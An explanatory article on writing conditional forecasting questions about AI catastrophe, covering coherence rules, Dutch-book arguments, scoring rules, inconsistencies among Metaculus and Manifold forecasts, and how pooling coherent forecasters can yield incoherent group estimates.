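# Designing conditional forecasting questions that yield coherent estimates of AI catastrophe

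## Conditional forecasts and what makes a set of them coherent

A conditional forecast is a probability for one event, assuming another event happens. Someone might put the chance of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) at 10% if AI systems take over the work of AI research by 2035, and at 5% if they do not. People who estimate this risk rely on such forecasts because there are no past AI catastrophes to count. They split one large question into several smaller ones, collect a probability for each, often from different people, and multiply the probabilities. The results can contradict each other, or the answer people give when asked the large question directly. Writing questions that avoid these contradictions, or at least make them visible, takes a little probability theory, most of which fits into one example.

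### One example in numbers

Let U be the outcome, the event whose probability we want to estimate. Here U is the event that AI causes the human population to fall by at least 10% within five years, at some point before 2100. Let B be a condition, an event that forecasters assume does or does not happen when they estimate the probability of U. Here B is the event that AI systems do AI research without human researchers by the end of 2035. Forecasting platforms call B the parent question and U the child question.

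Suppose a forecaster imagines a hundred equally likely futures. B happens in 60 of them, and U also happens in 6 of those 60. U happens in 2 of the 40 futures without B.

An unconditional forecast is a share of all hundred futures, so P(B) is 60% and P(U) is 8%. A conditional forecast is a share of only the futures where the condition holds. P(U | B), which reads "the probability of U given B", is 6 out of 60, or 10%, and P(U | not B) is 2 out of 40, or 5%. A joint probability is the chance that both events happen, so P(U and B) is 6 out of 100, or 6%. In everyday English, "the chance of automated research and then a catastrophe" could mean either the 10% or the 6%. Swapping U and B in the conditional also changes the result, since P(B | U) is 6 out of 8, or 75%.

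### The rules that tie the numbers together

The product rule links the three kinds of forecast:

P(U and B) = P(B) × P(U | B)

In the example, 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06. The law of total probability adds the other route to the outcome, the one that does not pass through the condition:

P(U) = P(U | B)P(B) + P(U | not B)(1 − P(B))

That gives 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08. Multiplying along a chain of conditions gives only the first term. Since the second term cannot be negative, the product is a lower bound, P(U) ≥ P(U | B)P(B), and it equals P(U) only when the outcome cannot happen without the condition.

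The same law gives a quick check for coherence. P(U) is an average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by P(B) and 1 − P(B), so it must lie between them. If the conditional forecasts are 10% and 5%, an unconditional forecast of 12% is incoherent for any value of P(B). Solving the equation for P(B) gives (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.10 − 0.05) = 1.4, a probability of 140%.

The remaining rules concern events that exclude or contain one another. A partition is a set of events of which exactly one must happen, so its probabilities must sum to 1. In the example, four events form a partition: both U and B (6%), B alone (54%), U alone (2%) and neither (38%). If one event contains another, the contained event cannot be more likely than the one containing it. People often break this last rule, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues illustrate it in *Scalable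 Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* with an imaginary judge who gives an event q a 0% chance but gives a 60% chance to q happening together with something else.

All these rules follow from the definition of coherence that Predd and colleagues use. A set of forecasts is coherent if and only if a single joint probability distribution implies every forecast in it. In the example, that distribution is 6, 54, 2 and 38, and all the other numbers can be calculated from it.

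### De Finetti's betting argument

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined coherence by treating probabilities as betting prices. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance should be willing to buy or sell, for $10, a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, de Finetti called a person's probabilities incoherent if someone else could combine bets at those prices so that one side was certain to lose. In an example from elsewhere in the encyclopedia, a person gives a probability of 0.51 each to a statement and its negation, and so would pay $1.02 for two tickets that together always pay exactly $1.

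A conditional forecast needs a special ticket, the called-off bet. The buyer pays the price, wins or loses on the outcome if the condition happens, and gets the money back if it does not. Gilio and Sanfilippo (2018), in *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events*, write the buyer's gain as a formula which, in the letters used here, is

gain = s × B × (U − p)

where s is the size of the bet, p is the forecast, and U and B count as 1 if they happen and 0 if they do not. When B is 0 the gain is 0, whatever U does.

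Take a second forecaster, who says that P(B) is 60%, P(U | B) is 10% and P(U) is 4%. None of the three looks odd alone. But the first two imply a floor of 6% under P(U), and a bettor who notices can make three trades at the forecaster's own prices:

- sell the forecaster a called-off bet that pays $100 on U given B, for $10;
- sell the forecaster a ticket that pays $10 if B happens, for $6;
- buy from the forecaster a ticket that pays $100 if U happens, for $4.

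| What happens | Bet on U given B | Bet on B | Bet on U | Bettor's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and U | −$90 | −$4 | +$96 | +$2 |
| B, no U | +$10 | −$4 | −$4 | +$2 |
| U, no B | $0 | +$6 | +$96 | +$102 |
| Neither | $0 | +$6 | −$4 | +$2 |

The forecaster loses at least $2 in every row. In the first two trades, the forecaster in effect buys "U and B" for $6, and in the third sells U, which also covers cases without B, for only $4. The converse theorem says that if the forecaster's prices obey the probability axioms, no finite set of bets guarantees the forecaster a loss.

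The force of this argument is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an incoherent person can refuse to bet, and that a bookmaker who took the opposite side of every trade would guarantee that person a gain. Incoherence therefore need not cost anyone money, and most people who publish a probability of AI catastrophe never offer to trade on it. The table still shows that the forecaster has valued overlapping things in two incompatible ways, so at least one of the three numbers has to change, but it doesn't show which.

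A coherent forecast can still be wrong. *Compound conditionals, Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, and Frank t-norms* (Gilio and Sanfilippo, 2020) shows that every value from 0 to 1 is coherent for a single conditional event whose result is open. Dividing both of the first forecaster's conditional forecasts by ten, to 1% and 0.5%, gives P(U) = 0.8%, and that set is also coherent. Deciding between the two sets requires evidence about AI.

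### Where published numbers come from

De Finetti's argument is about one person's probabilities, but the figures in public debate mostly come from groups. How a group arrives at its figures affects whether anything makes them follow the rules of probability.

Forecasting platforms combine the probabilities that people submit. Metaculus, the platform with the best-known questions on AI catastrophe, takes the median of everyone's latest forecasts, giving newer ones more weight. In its own illustration, forecasts of 80%, 60% and 20% produce a community forecast of 60%, which drops to 50% when the middle forecaster withdraws, although the other two forecasts have not changed. Metaculus also offers conditional pairs, which ask for the child question's probability twice, once if the parent resolves Yes and once if it resolves No. When the parent resolves, the site annuls the branch that did not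 happen and does not score it, so each branch works like a called-off bet without the money. Metaculus computes every community forecast separately and does not force the forecasts to add up to 100%, even in a group of questions where only one answer can be true.

Traders on a prediction market such as Kalshi buy and sell shares instead of stating probabilities. If a share pays $1 when an event happens, observers read a price of 8 cents as a probability of 8%. When prices are incoherent in the same way as the second forecaster's probabilities, a trader can make the three trades above, which in principle pushes the prices back towards coherence. A Metaculus user who notices the same problem can only leave a comment or revise their own forecast, which is one among many.

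In a forecasting tournament, organisers ask chosen participants a fixed list of questions over a limited time and report a summary of the answers, often each group's median. The most important tournament for AI risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 forecasters worked through four stages over four months, with incentives to be accurate and to write rationales that improved other people's forecasts. Some were specialists, and the others were "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and that months of discussion barely changed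 either group's forecasts.

### Rewarding honest forecasts

Platforms and tournaments need to give people a reason to state what they believe. A proper scoring rule does this because forecasters expect their best score when they report their true probability. A score equal to the probability given to whatever happened can instead reward misreporting. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with the question of whether a fair die will show a six. An honest answer of 17% scores 0.72 on average, but lowering the answer to 5% raises the average to 0.80.

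Two proper rules dominate in practice. Let p be the forecast, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared error, and lower is better:

Brier score = (p − x)²

If the forecaster's true belief is q, the expected score works out at (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second part does not depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals q, which is why honesty pays. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and higher is better:

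log score = ln(p) if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not

On the die question it gives the honest forecaster an average of −0.45 and the one who said 5% an average of −0.54.

The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters a good deal for rare events. Under the Brier score, a person who believes 1% but states 0.1% expects to lose about 0.00008, the same as a person who believes 50% but states 50.9%. The logarithmic score penalizes the first error more than eighty times as heavily as the second, which seems right if the first person has understated the risk of a catastrophe by a factor of ten. For the same reason, it penalizes overconfidence heavily. Moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithmic rule and accepts yes-or-no forecasts only between 0.1% and 99.9%, so forecasters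 cannot enter a probability below one in a thousand.

### Four outcomes under one name

All of this assumes that U means the same thing each time it appears, but definitions of "AI catastrophe" vary. The mildest common definition is the one in the example. Tamay (2018) used it in a Metaculus question about catastrophes of any cause, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, which is part of the Ragnarök series. The XPT used nearly the same threshold but counted deaths (more than 10% of humans within five years). Births can offset deaths, so the XPT's wording covers slightly more cases than a net fall in population.

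*Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a summary of the Ragnarök results, defines near extinction as a population fall of at least 10% within five years and at least 95% within 25 years. Every near extinction is therefore also a 10% catastrophe. This would be true even without the five-year condition, because a population that never lost more than 10% in five years could lose at most 41% in 25. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) asks whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the population by 95% or more. Because near extinction cannot happen without the catastrophe, the second term in the law of total probability is zero, and P(catastrophe) times the conditional forecast gives the whole probability of near extinction, provided the definitions match.

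The XPT defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people alive. To fall that low from about eight billion before 2100, the population would have to shrink by more than 99% within some 25-year period. Extinction is therefore a subset of near extinction if the questions share a deadline and a rule for attributing the outcome to AI. Without a deadline, the population could fall below 5,000 too slowly to count as near extinction. With a common deadline, a coherent forecaster must give extinction a probability no higher than that of near extinction, and near extinction a probability no higher than that of the 10% catastrophe.

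Existential catastrophe does not fit into that sequence. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys definitions of it and favours those based on the loss of most of the value, or expected value, of humanity's future. Premature extinction is the standard case, but Greaves also counts a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, which need not kill anyone. Conversely, a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity and was followed by full recovery would meet the 10% definition without being existential. Even extinction is not guaranteed to qualify, since Greaves allows that AI systems that replaced humanity might create large numbers of beings with good lives. The coherence rules therefore don't require either existential catastrophe or the 10% fall to be the more probable. A forecaster who expects AI to take control without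 mass killing can coherently give the first a probability of 20% and the second 5%.

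## Community forecasts of AI catastrophe that do not fit together

Metaculus hosts at least seven questions that bear on whether AI will destroy a large part of humanity or its future. Several people wrote them over several years, different groups of forecasters answer them, and nobody reconciles the results. Someone who looks up "the Metaculus number" for AI catastrophe can find 1%, 3% or 30%. A few of these gaps break the rules of probability. Most do not, because the questions define different events, but reconciling the numbers sometimes requires beliefs so odd that few forecasters are likely to hold them.

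### The Ragnarök chain

The Ragnarök series splits near extinction by AI into three questions. Will the population fall by at least 10% within five years at some point before 2100? If so, will AI be the cause? If AI is the cause, will the fall reach 95%? Multiplying the three forecast probabilities gives an estimate of the probability that AI causes near extinction.

In October 2024 Metaculus showed 30%, 37% and 68% for the three questions. A year later the 10% question stood at 33% and AI's share at 27%. By autumn 2025 the 95% question had dropped to 30%. The latest value for AI's share, from June 2026, is 25%. The 2025 values for the 10% question and AI's share appear beside two extinction questions discussed below, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) and *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (lbiii, 2024). The table gives the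 number of forecasters in brackets where Metaculus showed one.

| Date | 10% fall by 2100 | AI is the cause, if it happens | Fall reaches 95%, if AI is the cause | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 30% | 37% | 68% (226) | 7.5% |
| Autumn 2025 | 33% (413) | 27% (433) | 30% (309) | 2.7% |
| Newest values | 33% (413, October 2025) | 25% (468, June 2026) | 30% (309, autumn 2025) | 2.5% |

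The product fell by almost two thirds in a year, mostly because of the 95% question, which has been volatile. In August 2025, when the 10% question by Tamay stood at 35% with 398 forecasters, the 95% question was as low as 22%. It isn't clear that many people changed their minds. Between October 2024 and autumn 2025, the 95% question added 83 forecasters to its original 226, and since Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight, the newcomers could account for much of the drop.

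Forecasters also disagree widely around these medians. In August 2025, the middle half of forecasts on the 10% question ran from 10% to 60%. On AI's share, an earlier Metaculus reading with 384 forecasters ran from 10% to 66.6%. The implied probability of a 10% catastrophe caused by AI would be 1% for someone at the bottom of both ranges and 40% for someone at the top.

AI's share comes from separate questions about each possible cause of the catastrophe. If every catastrophe has a single principal cause, the answers should add up to 100%. One undated set of community forecasts has AI at 34%, nuclear war at 30%, "other" at 21%, natural pandemics at 11%, climate change at 6% and nanotechnology at 3%. These add up to 105%, not counting engineered pathogens, which have their own question. The forecasts break a coherence rule, but the effect on the chain is small. Scaling the six back to 100%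 would lower AI's share to about 32%, and adding pathogens would lower it a little more.

A harder problem is that more than one catastrophe can happen in a century. If a nuclear war in 2040 resolved the question about the cause, the chain of questions would not count an AI catastrophe in 2070. On that reading, the product of the forecasts is a lower bound on the chance of near extinction by AI.

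Forecasts also seem to disagree about when the risk would occur. In autumn 2025, the first two steps of the chain gave a probability of about 9% for a 10% catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. A later deadline allows a higher probability, but if both forecasts are right and refer to the same kind of catastrophe, more than three quarters of the century's risk would come after 2050. Metaculus users seem to expect most of the risk before then. In October 2025, 71 forecasters gave a median of February 2046 for when the last human will die if AI causes extinction before 2300.

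### Three questions about extinction

The direct questions concern the worst outcomes themselves, without going through the chain. One of them, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* by will_aldred (2024), is conditional on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks.

| Question | Forecast | Date | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
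| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people before 2100 | 2% | October 2025 | 76 |
| Humans extinct before 2100, from any cause | 1% | October 2025 | about 1,800 |
| Humans extinct five years after AGI | 2% | October 2025 | 142 |
| Humans extinct five years after AGI | 1% | between July and October 2026 | 168 |
| Extinction within 20 years of the population falling below 400 million, if it falls that far by 2100 | 22% | October 2025 | 44 |

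The 2% forecast for fewer than 5,000 survivors is coherent with the 2.7% that the chain gave for near extinction in the same season, because the more extreme event has the lower probability. If both forecasts were right, about three quarters of near extinctions caused by AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive.

The two questions define AI's role differently, though. The Ragnarök question requires AI to be the principal cause, while the 5,000 question counts any collapse that would have been extremely unlikely without substantial involvement of AI. A pandemic that terrorists designed with an AI system's help might count for the second but not the first. Some of the 2% may therefore come from scenarios that the 2.7% does not include.

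Three quarters looks high next to the 22% in the last row, since 400 million people is about 5% of today's population. The two figures can be reconciled because the 22% covers near extinctions from every cause. Suppose that whenever AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people, the survivors die within 20 years. Then AI alone accounts for 2 percentage points of extinction, and those 2 points can be 22% of all near extinctions only if near extinction has a total probability of at least 9%. More than 6 points of that would have to come from other causes and never end in extinction, but the track-record-weighted Ragnarök forecasts of September 2023 gave all non-AI causes together less than 0.3%. The other way to reconcile the figures is that small groups of survivors often last for decades.

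The 1% forecast for extinction from any cause is lower than the 2% forecast for AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people. Both can be right, because a world with 3,000 people left counts as a collapse below 5,000 but not as extinction. However, humanity must then still be alive in 2100 in at least half of the futures where AI cuts it below 5,000, and the 1% must cover extinctions from every other cause as well as from AI. A collapse in the 2090s could leave people alive at the deadline, but it is hard to believe that half of all such collapses would come that late or stop short of extinction.

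The two forecasts closest to contradicting each other are the 1% for extinction by 2100 and the 2% for extinction five years after AGI. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving by June 2045. If the 2% applied equally to all arrival dates, AGI arriving by then would alone contribute a 1.5% chance of extinction by 2050, more than the 1% that a much larger group of forecasters gave for the whole century. A coherent forecaster could hold both forecasts only by putting about half of the five-year risk on AGI that arrives after 2095, too late for extinction to follow by 2100. But the next set of questions shows that Metaculus users think late arrival is safer. The conflict eased in 2026, when the five-year forecast on Metaculus fell to 1%.

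The two questions contradict each other only if forecasters treated the five-year question's resolution date as a placeholder. That question closes and is due to resolve on 1 January 2036, so AGI would have to arrive by the start of 2031 for five years to pass in time. In the October 2025 forecasts, the chance of that was about 37%. If forecasters took the date as a real deadline, the product would be 0.02 × 0.37, or about 0.7%, and the two questions would agree.

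These community forecasts are all medians, and the means can be much higher. Around October 2024, when the 5,000 question had 44 forecasters, Metaculus showed a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%. For extinction five years after AGI, it showed a median of 1% and a mean of 13.2% among 70 forecasters. A minority of very high forecasts raises the mean but barely moves the median. The 1% median for fewer than 5,000 people was well below that month's 7.5% for near extinction, but the 19.1% mean was more than double it. This comparison is slightly uneven because the 7.5% is a product of medians. The next section explains why pooling creates gaps like this.

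Forecasters are just as divided on plain extinction. Early in 2025 the median on Metaculus was 1% among 1,285 forecasters, but a quarter of them gave 8% or more and another quarter gave 0.1%, the lowest value the site accepts. Some of those low answers may reflect a weak incentive to be accurate, since nobody would be alive to score the forecasts if extinction happened.

### Existential risk by the arrival date of AGI

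Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend ...* (2022) gives much higher numbers. In autumn 2025 the community put the risk at 50% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029, 28% if it arrives in the 2030s, 16% for 2040 to 2059 and 15% for 2060 to 2099. Because these periods do not overlap, the forecasts can be combined into a single figure using the law of total probability, given the probability that AGI arrives in each period.

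Metaculus has a separate question on when AGI will arrive, which is also used to determine when AGI has arrived for the risk question. In October 2025, about 1,800 forecasters gave a median arrival date of June 2033, with quartiles of October 2028 and June 2045, according to the values listed beside a related question by Anthony (2020). Spreading the probability evenly between those dates gives the following.

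| AGI arrives | Probability of arrival then | Existential risk if so | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 31% | 50% | 15.5% |
| 2030–2039 | 32% | 28% | 9.0% |
| 2040 or later | 37% | about 15% | 5.6% |
| Total | 100% | | about 30% |

The total does not depend heavily on the assumption of an even spread. The quartiles alone confine it to between about 24% and 36%, even if AGI that arrived after 2099 carried no risk. Very late arrival hardly matters, because early in 2025 Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) showed only 1.7% of the probability beyond 2199.

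The total probability of catastrophe changes when the forecast arrival date of AGI changes. Between July and October 2026, the median arrival date on Metaculus was 8 November 2030, with quartiles of March 2028 and October 2036 and about 1,900 forecasters. Combining this forecast with the risk figures from autumn 2025 raises the total to about 35%, even if nobody thinks AGI arriving on any given date is more dangerous than before. Anyone who quotes the total should therefore give the dates of both the risk figures and the arrival forecast.

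A 30% chance of existential catastrophe is compatible with a 1% chance of extinction, because humanity could lose its future without dying out. The risk question also runs until January 2125, 25 years longer than the extinction question, but late extinction can explain little of the gap. The forecast for the last human death has an upper quartile of 2086, so if AI causes extinction before 2300, there should be a 75% chance that it happens by 2086. The probability that AI causes extinction by 2086 cannot exceed the 1% forecast for extinction by 2100, so the probability that it does so before 2300 is at most about 1.3%.

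That leaves roughly 29 of the 30 points for catastrophes in which people survive, at least for the next few centuries. The chain also puts the chance of AI causing a 10% fall in population this century at about 9%, so at least 21 points would have to come from events that kill fewer people, kill them more slowly or happen after 2100. Forecasters who expect AI to take permanent control without mass killing could hold these views. It seems more likely that the risk question and the extinction question attract different people, or that many forecasters on the risk question were thinking of extinction.

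One person can answer the same questions without any such strain. They come from *Forecasting thread: How does AI risk level vary based on timelines?* (2022), an online discussion that Metaculus users turned into a question that October. One participant had guessed a total risk of about 50% and then gave each period a risk and a probability of arrival:

- before 2025, 65% risk and a 1% chance of arrival;
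- 2025 to 2030, 60% and 8%;
- 2030 to 2040, 55% and 28%;
- 2040 to 2060, 50% and 25%;
- after 2060, 45% and 38%.

The sum is 50.45%. The agreement proves little about AI, since the participant knew the target and could have adjusted the parts to reach it. It does show that a group of separate Metaculus questions lacks somebody to check the parts against the total.

### Errors in published combinations

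People who collect these forecasts have noticed the contradictions and have sometimes added new ones. The essay *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?* lists three Metaculus results: a 0.3% probability of extinction by 2100, an existential risk of 9.3% to 50% depending on when AGI arrives, and a probability of either 12.16% or 3.66% that the population falls by more than 95% by 2100.

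The essay attributes the last two figures to two ways of pooling forecasts. The higher one uses the community forecast, and the lower one uses the "Metaculus prediction", which gave more weight to forecasters with good track records and corrected for their past errors. Pooling alone could explain the gap even if the two methods differed only modestly at each step. If they differed by a factor of 1.5 at each of three steps, their products would differ by a factor of 3.4, about the gap the essay found.

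A simpler explanation may be that the essay's two figures describe different events. The summary of the Ragnarök results that supplied the definition of near extinction in the previous section has a table of track-record-weighted forecasts for September 2023. In that table, the risks of near extinction from all causes add up to 3.66%, and the risks of a 10% catastrophe combine to 12.16% if the causes are treated as independent. If the essay's figures have the same origin, they share one pooling rule, although the essay presents them as estimates of a single event under two different rules. The match on 12.16% could be a coincidence, because many products of rounded percentages give that number (32% times 38% is one). Still, the example shows how hard it is to check a combined figure when its components aren't given.

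The essay treats the 0.3% for extinction as contradicting the other forecasts. One reader replied that a 95% fall in population and extinction are different events. The figures were then 3.5% and 0.5%, and the reader is right that a forecaster can consistently hold both, by believing that a 95% fall leads to extinction about 14% of the time. Whether such a belief is reasonable depends on the figures used. With the essay's 0.3% for extinction, the implied chance is 8% if near extinction is at 3.66% and 2.5% if it is at 12.16%. The 44 forecasters who answered nearly the same conditional question directly said 22%, which is hard to reconcile with 8% and much harder with 2.5%.

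The range for existential risk does not strictly contradict the 0.3% either. If AGI were certain to arrive this century and the risk were 9.3%, the lowest the essay lists, the two estimates would still be consistent as long as no more than about 3% of existential catastrophes were extinctions before 2100.

The Ragnarök summary contradicts itself. Its September 2023 table gives AI alone a 3.39% chance of causing near extinction by 2100, but the surrounding text gives only about 1.9% for all causes together, including AI. The summary first appeared in June 2022, when the AI figure was 1.56%, and the author later updated the table but apparently not the total. Recalculating with the September 2023 values, and treating the causes as independent as the summary does, raises the total chance of near extinction to 3.65% and lowers the chance of any 10% catastrophe from about 17% to about 12%.

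### A market built on a question tree

Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, offers a cleaner test because one page lists prices for the same outcome under several conditions. That page, *Conditional on the following events ...*, uses the same outcome as lbiii's Metaculus question and takes its conditions from a Forecasting Research Institute study of question trees, which a later section discusses further. In May 2026 the page's eight prices formed four pairs.

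| Condition | Price if it happens | Price if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes "administrative disempowerment" (broadly, people lose administrative control to AI) before 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years between 2023 and 2030 | 13% | 5% |
| Someone shuts down an AI system for seeking power before 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| The response to an AI catastrophe before 2050 is insufficient | 66% | 4% |

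P(U) must lie between the two conditional forecasts in each pair. The range is 8% to 34% for the disempowerment prices, 5% to 13% for the revenue prices, and 13% to 45% for the shutdown prices, so only 13% is consistent with all three.

The last pair also spans 13%, but it does not constrain P(U) in the same way. Both conditions assume an AI catastrophe before 2050 and differ only in how well people respond, so neither covers futures without such a catastrophe. The pair therefore bounds the probability of the outcome *given* a catastrophe before 2050 between 4% and 66%, and P(U) itself could lie outside that range.

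The prices are barely coherent, and only with probabilities that no sensible trader would accept. If P(U) is exactly 13%, the shutdown pair implies that the probability of a shutdown is (13 − 13) / (45 − 13), or zero, and the revenue pair implies that the probability of continued doubling is (13 − 5) / (13 − 5), or 100%. Allowing for rounding to whole percentages, the probability of a shutdown is still at most about 3%, and that of revenue doubling at least 87%. If a trader instead gives each event an even chance, the shutdown prices imply that P(U) is 29%, and the revenue prices imply 9%.

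This is weak evidence of what informed people believe, because the page listed only two traders and a total volume of 230 mana, less than a quarter of the 1,000 that Manifold offers a new user. One modest bet could probably have moved several of the prices.

The same outcome had a probability of 2% on Metaculus in October 2025. Two separate groups can disagree without breaking any coherence rule, but a calculation that combines their numbers will reflect the disagreement. Metaculus also asks whether the policy response will be insufficient if AI kills more than a million people before 2050, and 34 forecasters put this at 80% in October 2025. Weighting Manifold's 66% and 4% by that answer gives a 54% chance that such a catastrophe ends with fewer than 5,000 people alive. Taking Metaculus's 2% as the total would then imply that the chance of AI killing a million people before 2050 is below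 4%. The Ragnarök chain gives AI about a 9% chance of causing a 10% fall in population by 2100, so more than half of that risk would have to come after 2050, a conclusion that depends largely on the bets of two people.

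## Why coherent forecasters can produce an incoherent combined estimate

Combining the forecasts of people whose individual forecasts are coherent can produce an incoherent set of numbers, or a coherent set that nobody in the group believes. The contradictions on Metaculus and Manifold could therefore appear even if no forecaster made a careless mistake. Forecasters do make such mistakes, and the next section covers them.

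### Three coherent forecasters

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo each give the three forecasts below about a condition B and an outcome U. The last column follows from the other three by the law of total probability, so each person's forecasts are coherent.

| | P(B) | P(U given B) | P(U given not B) | P(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10% | 30% | 2% | 4.8% |
| Ben | 40% | 10% | 1% | 4.6% |
| Cleo | 2% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

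A platform that takes medians would publish the middle number in each column, which is 10%, 10%, 1% and 4.6%. Recombining the first three gives 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 1.9%, less than half the published 4.6% for the same event. A quick check that 4.6% lies between the two conditional forecasts wouldn't catch the problem. With those conditional forecasts, a 4.6% estimate requires P(B) to be (4.6 − 1) / (10 − 1), or 40%, but the published median is 10%.

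The medians are inconsistent because they come from different people. The 10% for B is Ada's forecast, and the other three medians are Ben's. Using them together pairs Ada's view of how likely B is with Ben's view of the consequences, a combination neither of them holds. Similarly, the 7.5% from the Ragnarök chain in October 2024 is the product of three medians that may come from three different people.

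Means do a little better in this example. The column averages are 17.3%, 15%, 1.03% and 3.20%, and recombining the first three gives 3.45% instead of 3.20%. This gap has an exact explanation, and it can be very large in other cases.

### The covariance behind the gap

Write b for a person's P(B), c for P(U | B) and d for P(U | not B). The law of total probability then becomes

P(U) = d + b × (c − d)

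The difference c − d is how much the person thinks B raises the chance of U. Averaging this equation over the group means averaging a product, and the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus a covariance:

average P(U) = recombined averages + Cov(b, c − d)

The covariance is the average, across the three forecasters, of each person's deviation from the mean b multiplied by their deviation from the mean c − d. The products are −0.0103 for Ada, −0.0113 for Ben and +0.0139 for Cleo, which average to −0.0025. Subtracting 0.25 percentage points from 3.45% gives the correct 3.20%. The covariance is negative because Ben, who gives B by far the highest probability of the three, thinks B matters less than Ada thinks it does.

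Suppose Ada and Ben now exchange only their forecasts for B. The first three columns still contain the same numbers, so the recombined averages still give 3.45%. But Ada now puts U at 13.2% and Ben puts it at 1.9%, so the average P(U) rises to 5.1%. The medians happen to match, at 1.9%, because Ben's number is the middle one in every column. Someone who sees only the combined forecast for each of the three questions cannot tell the two cases apart, because the covariance depends on which answers came from the same person.

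Long chains make this worse. For example, a catastrophe might require six steps, with half of a group giving each step a 90% chance, given the previous ones, and the other half giving each step 10%. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the six averages gives 1.6%. But the first half's answers imply a 53% chance for the whole chain and the other half's imply almost none, so the group's average estimate is 26.6%, about 17 times the product. If people who worry about AI tend to give high answers at every step, which seems plausible, multiplying average answers will understate the group's average estimate.

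The gap disappears if all forecasters give B the same probability, or if they all think B makes the same difference to U. It can also cancel out by chance. Adding more forecasters does not remove it, because the covariance reflects how beliefs vary together across the population. For example, a thousand copies each of Ada, Ben and Cleo would still produce 3.45% and 3.20%.

### What the group should say about U given B

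The simple average of the three conditional forecasts is 15%, but the group's average beliefs imply a conditional probability of 13.7%. Suppose each person imagines 1,000 futures. B happens in 100 of Ada's, 400 of Ben's and 20 of Cleo's, or 520 in all. U also happens in 30 of Ada's 100, 40 of Ben's 400 and 1 of Cleo's 20, or 71 in all. Dividing 71 by 520 gives 13.7%.

Each person's conditional forecast has to count in proportion to that person's P(B):

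group P(U | B) = sum of P(B) × P(U | B) over everyone, divided by the sum of P(B)

Ben gets 77% of the weight, Ada 19% and Cleo 4%. The corresponding estimate conditional on not-B, with each person weighted by 1 − P(B), is 1.01%. Recombining 17.3%, 13.7% and 1.01% gives 3.20%, which eliminates the gap.

In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) trace this weighting to a theorem by Howard Raiffa and defend it with a horse race example. Daniel thinks a horse called Sugar probably won yesterday, and Fang thinks she probably lost. They are equally expert, so at first their opinions about today's race deserve equal weight. Once they learn that Sugar won, Daniel has the better record, and it seems right to give his opinion more weight. Similarly, if B happens, Ben's view of what comes next gains influence because he was the least surprised.

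The defence works best if a weight is the probability that a forecaster's whole outlook is correct. It is weaker if forecasting B and forecasting its effects are separate skills. An engineer might doubt that AI systems will take over AI research soon, yet understand better than the other forecasters what would follow if they did. The formula would give that engineer's conditional forecast almost no weight.

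Ignoring the formula also causes problems for a group whose members are all coherent. *Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014) describes a company board split into two equal blocs. One bloc gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory 1/3, and the other reverses the numbers. Everyone agrees that the factories' outcomes are independent, and the board bets using the average of its members' probabilities.

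A stockbroker offers the board a bet for $20,000 that pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Both blocs put the chance of that at 5/9, so the board values the bet at about $20,560 and buys it. The anvil factory then fails, and the broker offers a second bet for $18,000 that pays $37,000 if the balloon factory also fails. The blocs' average probability of that is 1/2, so the board values the bet at $18,500 and buys it too. The board has now paid $38,000 for two bets, exactly one of which will pay $37,000, so it is certain to lose $1,000. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the broker would have sold the board a matching bet on the balloon factory succeeding, and the board would have lost the same amount.

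Raiffa's weights would have prevented the board's loss. The bloc that expected anvils to fail gains weight when they do, and because that bloc is optimistic about balloons, the group's probability that balloons also fail drops from 1/2 to 4/9. At that probability the bet is worth only about $16,400, so the board turns it down.

### Linear and logarithmic pooling

Averaging probabilities with fixed weights is called linear pooling. The main alternative is logarithmic pooling. In the example, each person spreads 100% over four possibilities (both events, B alone, U alone and neither). Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of the three people's probabilities for each possibility, then scales the four results to add up to 100%.

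The table compares both pools with the question-by-question medians and means. Both treat the three people equally at the start.

| | Medians of each question | Means of each question | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(B) | 10% | 17.3% | 17.3% | 9.9% |
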